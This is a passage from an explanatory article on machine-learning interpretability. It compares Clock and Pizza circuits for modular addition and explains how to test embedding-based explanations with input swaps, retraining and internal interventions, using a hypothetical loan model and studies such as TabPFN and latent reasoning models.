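The "Pizza" procedure starts with the same two points but avoids multiplying them:

1. Look up the two points, at 300° and 90°.
2. Average them. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre at 15°, as does the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 1, such as 0 and 1 or 6 and 7.
3. Work out which line the midpoint is on and double its angle to 30°. Absolute values are enough for this, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The score of each answer c is approximately |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

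The name comes from the lines, which divide the circle like slices of pizza. The extra factor in the last step makes the score depend on how far apart the two numbers are:

| Sum | Clock score for the right answer | Pizza score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0 |

The midpoint of two opposite numbers on the circle, such as 1 and 7, is the centre, which is on every line, so the Pizza procedure can't add them using this circle. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get low scores. A network can compensate by combining several circles, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one may be closer together on another.

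### How the researchers told them apart

Zhong and colleagues compared two networks. Model A gave both numbers constant attention, and Model B learned how much attention to give each, which allows it to multiply. Both models' embeddings were about 99.8% circular on the paper's measure, so they could not be told apart from a map of their embeddings.

One test compared how an answer's score responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings. The two responses should be identical in the Pizza algorithm, which depends only on the sum of the embeddings, but they usually differ in the Clock algorithm. Their average cosine similarity was 0.99 in Model A and 0.33 in Model B.

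Another test used a measure called distance irrelevance:

q = (average spread of the right answer's score among pairs with the same a − b) / (spread among all pairs),

where spread means standard deviation. A value near 0 means that the score depends almost entirely on the difference between the two numbers, which the Pizza's extra factor would cause. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85.

Zhong and colleagues also removed all but one circle from the embeddings. Model A's accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for certain differences between the numbers, while Model B's accuracy did not vary with the difference. On Model A's isolated circles, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that, in artificial data, each procedure's formulas explained 81% of the other's output, so a 75% fit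 is weak support for the Clock.

Model A also gives direct evidence that visible structure in an embedding table can be unimportant. Its table had six circles. The network was 99.7% accurate with only the three main circles and 16.7% accurate with only the other three. Elsewhere, the paper gives 91.4% for three circles, so the first figure is uncertain, but the gap is large either way. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the extra circles formed early in training to help with nearly opposite numbers. The network later relied on them much less, but they remained in the table.

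### One procedure or two?

Two papers from 2025 dispute how different these networks are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the networks all follow one abstract procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Under this theorem, remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, the neurons associated with one circle respond to a group of possible answers that are close together on that circle. Each circle gives a different group, and combining the groups singles out the right answer.

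To test this, McCracken and colleagues replaced the activity of individual neurons with simple waves fitted to it. Accuracy stayed at 100% across a wide range of training settings, although later layers of transformers needed more complicated waves. This is good evidence for a shared plan, but the plan is deliberately general. The researchers compare it to a search algorithm that programmers can implement in different ways, and accept that Clock and Pizza circuits could carry it out very differently.

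Many of the networks in *The Clock and the Pizza* had embeddings that looked like lines or looping curves instead of circles. According to McCracken and colleagues, these shapes appear when the plotted principal components belong to different circles, so they result from the choice of components and do not indicate a new procedure.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the Clock, as originally described, doesn't occur in practice. They analysed the published Clock network and found that the input to one group of its first-layer neurons formed a flat disc, the same shape that the Pizza's midpoints make, with two principal components explaining over 99% of the variance. They also trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. The constant-attention and learned-attention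 designs gave very similar results.

Their evidence shows that the two kinds of network are more similar than they first seemed, but not that they are the same. When they repeated the earlier tests, the results for the two designs overlapped, and neither test always separated them. But on the test of responses to the two embeddings, the statistical distance between the designs was 0.78, which they label "very strong". They also found that some neurons in the learned-attention networks contain the multiplied terms that the Clock needs.

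Later work hasn't settled the matter. The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* scored between 0.976 and 0.990 on distance irrelevance, far from the Pizza's range. These scores fit the Clock, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also got high scores from a design that concatenates the two embeddings, and they don't regard that design as a Clock.

If Zhong and colleagues are right, a circular table is compatible with two different procedures, so it cannot identify the one in use. McCracken and colleagues argue that there is one general plan, but even if they are right, the table doesn't show how a particular network carries it out. The difference can matter in practice, because a Pizza-like network is less reliable for nearly opposite numbers. McCracken and colleagues also found the plan by studying neurons rather than the circle.

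The account by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues allows the least variation in procedure, but even there an analyst can't tell from the embedding table alone which pairs of inputs the next layer can distinguish. Two of their designs start with circular embeddings but combine them differently. One adds the two embeddings, which produces a disc, and the other concatenates them, which produces a torus (a doughnut shape) that keeps both angles separate. On a 12-hour clock, the disc puts 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 at the same point, while the torus keeps them apart.

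An ordered row of income bands, like the one in life2vec, also doesn't show how a model uses income. One loan model could add 0.002 to the score for each step up through 100 bands. Another could use the same embeddings to add 0.2 for everyone above band 50 and ignore other income differences. The gap between the lowest and highest bands would be about 0.2 in both models, but an applicant who moved from band 50 to band 51 would gain 0.002 in the first and 0.2 in the second.

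## How to test an explanation drawn from embeddings

"The model treats nurses and teachers alike" is a claim about the model's output, so an analyst can test it by making changes and watching the scores. The analyst should write down the expected result beforehand, because almost any result can look like support for a vague claim. For the loan model, two predictions would be enough:

- Swapping "nurse" and "waiter" changes an applicant's score by at least 0.05 on average.
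- Swapping "nurse" and "teacher" changes it by less than 0.05 on average.

If swapping nurse and waiter changes very little, the model hardly relies on the difference between them. If swapping nurse and teacher changes a lot, the map misrepresents how the model treats them. The threshold of 0.05 is arbitrary, and a real lender would choose the smallest change that could affect its decisions.

### Three tests on a trained model

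All numbers in this example are invented. Three loan models share the embedding table from earlier: nurse (0.6, 0.8), teacher (0.8, 0.6), electrician (1.6, 1.2) and waiter (−0.6, 0.8). Their maps are therefore identical, and nurse and teacher are the closest pair on all of them. Each model computes a score from region and income band, then adds a contribution from the occupation's embedding (x, y):

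- Steep model: 0.2x + 0.1y
- Flat model: 0.002x + 0.001y
- Skewed model: 0.3y − 0.3x

In the steep model, being a nurse adds 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.20 to the score and being a teacher adds 0.22, so replacing one with the other changes the score by 0.02. The table gives the average size of the change for each test, with a quarter of applicants in each occupation.

| Test | Steep | Flat | Skewed |
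|---|---|---|---|
| Swap nurse and teacher | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.12 |
| Swap nurse and waiter | 0.24 | 0.0024 | 0.36 |
| Swap teacher and electrician | 0.22 | 0.0022 | 0.06 |
| Shuffle all occupations | 0.18 | 0.0018 | 0.22 |
| Give nurse and teacher their average embedding | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.06 |
| Give nurse and waiter their average embedding | 0.12 | 0.0012 | 0.18 |

Only the steep model meets both predictions. In the flat model, the cluster is real but occupation hardly matters. The skewed model relies heavily on occupation, but it treats teachers more like electricians than like nurses.

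Swapping one value for another at the input shows how the model treats that pair. The output-difference distance for a pair is the resulting change in the model's output, averaged over many real applications. The analyst can correlate these distances with the distances between embeddings, but also has to look at the size of the changes and at the pair that the claim is about. Across the six pairs of occupations, the correlation is 0.99 for both the steep and the flat model, because it ignores the size of the changes. It is still 0.82 for the skewed model, which gets the nurse–teacher pair wrong.

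Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared distances between internal vectors with distances between outputs in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They used questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the model's internal vectors and output probabilities for each correct answer. They then fitted one curve through the averaged vectors and another through the averaged outputs. For questions about ages, straight-line distances between internal vectors correlated at only 0.36 with distances along the output curve, while distances along the internal curve correlated at 0.999. For months, the correlations were 0.53 and 0.89.

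Part of this improvement comes from the method, since distances along two curves that pass through the same answers in the same order usually correlate strongly. The interventions are better evidence. When Wurgaft and colleagues moved an internal vector along the curve, the model's answer went through the days in order, but when they moved it in a straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours.

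Shuffling the whole feature shows how much the model relies on it overall. This test identifies the flat model but can't distinguish the steep model from the skewed one, because it doesn't show which occupations the model treats alike. Shuffling also creates unrealistic rows unless the analyst shuffles only among similar applicants.

Replacing a cluster's embeddings with their average shows whether the model uses the differences within the cluster. A small change in the scores supports the map only if averaging a mixed group, such as nurse and waiter, changes them much more. In the steep model, the changes are 0.01 for the cluster and 0.12 for the mixed group. The flat model has the same ratio, so the analyst also needs to shuffle the feature. With dozens of occupations, the analyst can average within every cluster at once. If the scores barely change, but shuffling the feature changes them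 a lot, the clusters capture most of what the model uses.

### What retraining can establish

The remaining tests train new models, so they provide evidence about the data and the training method. They can't show directly what the lender's existing model does.

Retraining with other random seeds shows whether a pattern recurs or belongs to a single run. Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026), in *Link Prediction or Perdition*, provide a suitable measure. For two runs, they find each value's K nearest neighbours and compute

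overlap = average over all values of (number of shared neighbours / K).

If nurse's three nearest neighbours are teacher, midwife and clerk in one run, and teacher, midwife and driver in another, nurse's overlap is 2/3. Unrelated maps would also share some neighbours by chance. With 30 occupations and five neighbours for each (K = 5), their expected overlap is 5/29, or about 0.17.

Méroué and colleagues applied the measure to models that predict missing links in a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as which drugs treat which diseases. They trained seven kinds of model with five seeds each. Models with similar overall accuracy had very different neighbours and made different individual predictions. Changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the training examples, caused about as much instability as changing everything at once.

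Earlier work had found similar instability in word and network embeddings. Hellrich and Hahn first drew attention to it in word embeddings, where nearest neighbours varied substantially between random seeds, according to *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings* (2026). Schumacher, Wolf and colleagues tested five methods that embed the points of a network, such as the members of a social network, in *The Effects of Randomness on the Stability of Node Embeddings* (2020). The geometry of the embeddings and the classes that a model assigned to individual points both varied significantly between runs, while overall accuracy stayed about the same.

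Two models that behave the same can have a low overlap, because rescaling can change the neighbours without changing any output. The analyst should therefore also compare output-difference distances between runs. Correlations among the inputs could produce the same clusters every time, so a high overlap doesn't prove that a model uses the pattern.

Retraining with shuffled targets tests whether a cluster depends on the target. The analyst randomly reassigns the "repaid" labels among the applicants and retrains the model with the same settings. This breaks the link between occupation and repayment but preserves which occupations, regions and income bands appear together. If nurse and teacher still end up close together across several shuffles, the cluster doesn't depend on repayment. If the cluster disappears, repayment helped to create it, although the finished model may no longer use it.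 With a frozen embedding table from a text model, the cluster would survive unchanged, as it should, because repayment played no part in making it.

This kind of comparison also guards against patterns that only look meaningful. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) examined plots of attention, the weights with which a language model combines information from different words. The plots still looked linguistically structured after the researchers shuffled the words' embeddings or added noise to the attention calculation. They judged this by eye, but that is also how people usually read such plots.

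Retraining without occupation shows whether other inputs can replace it. If accuracy on new applicants falls by more than it varies between seeds, occupation contains useful information that region and income band lack. If accuracy stays the same, the original model may still rely on occupation.

### How dependable are internal interventions?

Averaging the embeddings in a cluster changes the model's internal vectors, which can have unintended effects. The average of nurse and teacher is (0.7, 0.7), an embedding that no applicant has. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily an intervention can create unnatural vectors. For example, if the natural vectors fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which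 is outside the disc at a distance of 1.41 from the origin.

They also found such shifts with three common intervention methods. A shift is harmless if later layers don't respond to it, but harmful if it activates a part of the network that natural inputs leave inactive, because the model may then give the expected answer for the wrong reason. The loan analyst can avoid the problem by giving both occupations the embedding for "nurse", which the model has seen before. This has the same effect as changing "teacher" to "nurse" in the input.

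Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how well interventions do what researchers intend. They gave BERT sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb should be "locks" because "boy" is singular. They then altered BERT's internal vectors to change or remove the information that the subject is singular. Separate probes checked the result on two scores from 0 to 1:

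- Completeness (C) is how fully the intervention changed the intended property, here the number of the subject.
- Selectivity (S) is how well it preserved another property, here the number of the nearby noun "keys".

Reliability is 2CS / (C + S), which is low if either score is low. The table gives each method's best result in BERT's final layer.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
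|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Changes the value, using linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Changes the value, using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Changes the value, using a nonlinear probe | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Changes the value, using a nonlinear probe | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Removes the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the property | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

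No method was reliable in every layer. AlterRep was best in the last three of BERT's twelve layers, and the methods with nonlinear probes were best in the other nine. Methods that changed the value were more complete than those that removed it. More reliable interventions generally had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb.

Given these scores, if removing a property with INLP, the method behind amnesic probing, doesn't change the output, the property may still be partly present. If an intervention with low selectivity has a large effect, the cause may be damage to other properties. However, the comparison may be unfair to removal. Complete removal should leave the checking probe undecided between singular and plural, but the probe never trained on such a case because every subject in an English sentence is singular or plural. Canby and colleagues consider this a likely reason for the low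 scores. They also tested only one model on one task.

Swapping occupations at the input has the opposite weakness. It changes the occupation completely, but also everything that goes with it. Replacing "nurse" with "waiter" changes sector, typical pay and training at once, so the result can't show that the model responds to public-sector employment in particular.

### Visible reasoning patterns that made no difference

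The gap between what patterns suggest and what interventions show is especially clear in latent reasoning models. Before answering, these language models compute a few internal vectors, called latent thoughts, instead of writing out intermediate steps. Earlier researchers had found promising patterns in these vectors. In one model, Coconut, the latent thoughts appeared to represent several possible paths through a graph and gradually narrow them down. In another, CODI, researchers could decode intermediate results of arithmetic problems from the latent thoughts.

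Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, compared these models with controls. One control had the same training schedule as Coconut, but fixed learned tokens took the place of its thoughts, so it couldn't pass one thought on to the next. It showed the same narrowing pattern. They then removed the thoughts from each model and measured its accuracy, in percent:

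| Model | Graph task, with thoughts | Graph task, without | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Control with fixed tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut with altered training schedule | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |

Coconut's pattern appeared in the graph task, where removing the thoughts made almost no difference. The same kind of model did depend on its thoughts for arithmetic. A model might use its thoughts when they are present but reach the answer another way when they are missing, so Aswal and colleagues also ran the model on a different problem and inserted only the thoughts from the original one. In the graph task, this recovered none of the original answer.

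However, strongly amplifying the directions to which the loss was most sensitive could change answers even in the graph task. The thoughts can therefore influence the model, but the amplification went up to 100 times the natural size, so this is weak evidence that they normally do. All the experiments used small models with six thoughts each. Aswal and colleagues recommend finding the directions that affect the output before studying their geometry. An analyst of the loan model could likewise map occupations only along the directions that affect the score.

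### When geometry is informative

The arrangement of feature embeddings can match independent evidence about which features a model uses. Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, studied TabPFN, a transformer that trains once on millions of artificial tables and can then make predictions for a new table without retraining. They generated 1,500 rows with two features that determined the answer and six random ones. On new rows, TabPFN scored 0.974 on a measure of ranking quality where 0.5 is chance. The embeddings of informative and random features were mixed together in the third layer but formed separate groups by the twelfth and last layer.

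In the last layer, attention concentrated on the same two features, which also had by far the largest SHAP values (estimates of Shapley values). The geometry is informative here because Hu and Ghelichi knew which features mattered, and because SHAP values come from the model's output. Attention is less independent evidence because the model computes it from the embeddings. Each point also represents a whole feature, whereas an occupation map shows the values of one feature.

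When Hu and Ghelichi added features that were correlated with the informative ones, accuracy stayed high, but attention spread to the correlated features. With eight of them in the table, one of the two original features dropped out of the top two by SHAP value. Hu and Ghelichi used only artificial data and didn't intervene on the embeddings, so they haven't shown that the separation itself helps TabPFN ignore noise.

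Another approach is to build the geometry from the model's decisions. Ghorbani, Berenbaum and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Importance Scores*, introduced a method called Feature Vectors for collections of decision trees. A decision tree reaches a prediction through a path of conditions, such as "income above band 3" followed by "region is North". The method works as follows:

1. Train many trees, giving each split a random subset of the features so that similar features all get a chance to appear.
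2. Collect about 100,000 decision paths and count how often each pair of features appears close together on a path.
3. Reduce the table of counts to two numbers per feature.

The length of a feature's vector on the map reflects how often the trees use that feature, and so how important it is. Two features at a similar angle appear alongside the same other features, which suggests that they are interchangeable. Co-occurrence matters here because it is measured in the rules that produce the predictions. In one artificial dataset with twenty features, six formed three pairs, and the members of each pair were interchangeable in the rule for the answer. The map recovered the pairs, which correlations could not have revealed because the features were independent.

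Ghorbani and colleagues checked the angles with knockoffs, artificial copies that relate to the other features in the same way as the originals but add no information about the answer. Features were closer in angle to their own knockoffs than to random partners, with p-values near 0.01. To check the lengths, they removed the most important features one by one and retrained. Accuracy fell about as fast as it did with rankings from permutation importance or SHAP. They didn't test whether swapping two features with similar angles leaves a trained model's predictions unchanged. The map describes the trees that produced it, so it would not explain a neural network trained on the same records.

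*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (Meijer and Bos, 2025) presents a method for explaining the distance between two embeddings. To explain why a picture of a bee is near or far from a picture of a fly, the method hides random parts of the bee picture 1,000 times and measures the distance each time. It then compares which parts were hidden in the 10% of cases with the largest distances and the 10% with the smallest. In this example, the wings brought the two pictures closer together and the bee's stripes pushed them apart.

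This test uses interventions to show what the distance depends on. The explanations changed little when Meijer and Bos slightly altered the pictures. They mostly lost their structure when the researchers progressively scrambled the network's weights, as they should if the explanations depend on what the network has learned. Scrambling one layer at a time gave weaker evidence, since for one layer the new explanation still had a correlation of 0.92 with the original. Another limitation is that hiding parts of a picture creates unnatural inputs.

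Meijer and Bos tested their method on pictures and captions but not on tabular data. Hiding other inputs has no effect on an ordinary embedding table, because "nurse" always has the same row. The method could be useful for contextual embeddings like TabTransformer's, where an analyst could hide an applicant's region and see whether "nurse" moves away from "teacher". Even then, it would explain the distance between them without showing whether that distance affects the score.

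### How recommender systems rank features

Companies with very large embedding tables have a financial reason to find out which tables matter. *Intelligent Embedding Pruning for Large-Scale Recommendation Models* (Khazane, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) describes three systems at Meta with between 423 and 1,012 categorical features. The method ranks the features by permutation importance or by Shapley values estimated from random samples, then removes more rows from the tables of unimportant features.

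On a medium-sized model, this saved 28.4% of memory and raised the error measure by about 1.4%. Pruning the largest tables most heavily saved 25% of memory and raised the error measure by about 2.2%. Computing the ranking added 4–11% to training time. The order of the top 100 features was fairly stable over a month, with a rank correlation of 0.85 to 0.92. Shuffling worked better than Shapley sampling on the one model used to compare them.

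Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *SHARK*, report that shuffling is common in industry but slow with billions of records. At the video company Kuaishou, they used an approximation that does involve embedding geometry:

estimated change in loss = g · (ē − e),

where e is the embedding of the current value, ē is the feature's average embedding and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to e. An embedding can be far from the average and still give an estimate of zero if g is at right angles to the difference. The formula therefore counts distance only in directions that affect the loss. Removing one feature can make another more important, so they remove the least important table, briefly retrain and calculate the ranking again.

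### Uses for an untested map

An untested map can help an analyst find errors in the data. If "nurse" and "registered nurse" have nearly identical embeddings, they may be two labels for the same job. If "electrician" is far from every other skilled trade, the analyst can check whether a faulty import mixed up its records. The map can also reveal ambiguous labels, such as "May" in the Wikipedia embeddings of months. The analyst can confirm or rule out each error by checking the records, without assuming that the model uses the pattern.

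A map can also suggest hypotheses. If regions with similar ethnic make-up cluster together, an analyst has good reason to test whether the loan model uses region as a proxy for ethnicity, and the map shows which regions to swap first. The analyst should still test some pairs of regions from outside the clusters.

An analyst who uses embeddings to merge categories, or transfers the embeddings to another model, can test the result by measuring how well the resulting model predicts. Guo and Berkhahn transferred their embeddings to other prediction methods and judged them by the error in predicted sales. In *Reducing the dimensionality and granularity in hierarchical categorical variables*, Wilsens, Antonio and Claeskens (2024) used embeddings to simplify categories with several levels, such as countries within continents. They learn an embedding for each country, average these to get one for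 each continent, and merge countries whose embeddings cluster together. They can also merge a country into its continent. In simulations, the merged categories closely matched the true groups, in which all values have the same effect on the outcome, and gave a better balance between accuracy and simplicity.

Merging categories doesn't always work. *InsurTech innovation using natural language processing* (2025) describes grouping text embeddings of business types into 24 clusters for insurance pricing. The researchers judged that the clusters didn't compress the feature adequately and instead tried 24 numerical features taken directly from the embeddings. Businesses with similar descriptions don't necessarily have similar insurance risks, so a lender that merges "nurse" and "teacher" should compare the new model's predictions with the old one's on applicants who weren't in either model's training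 data.
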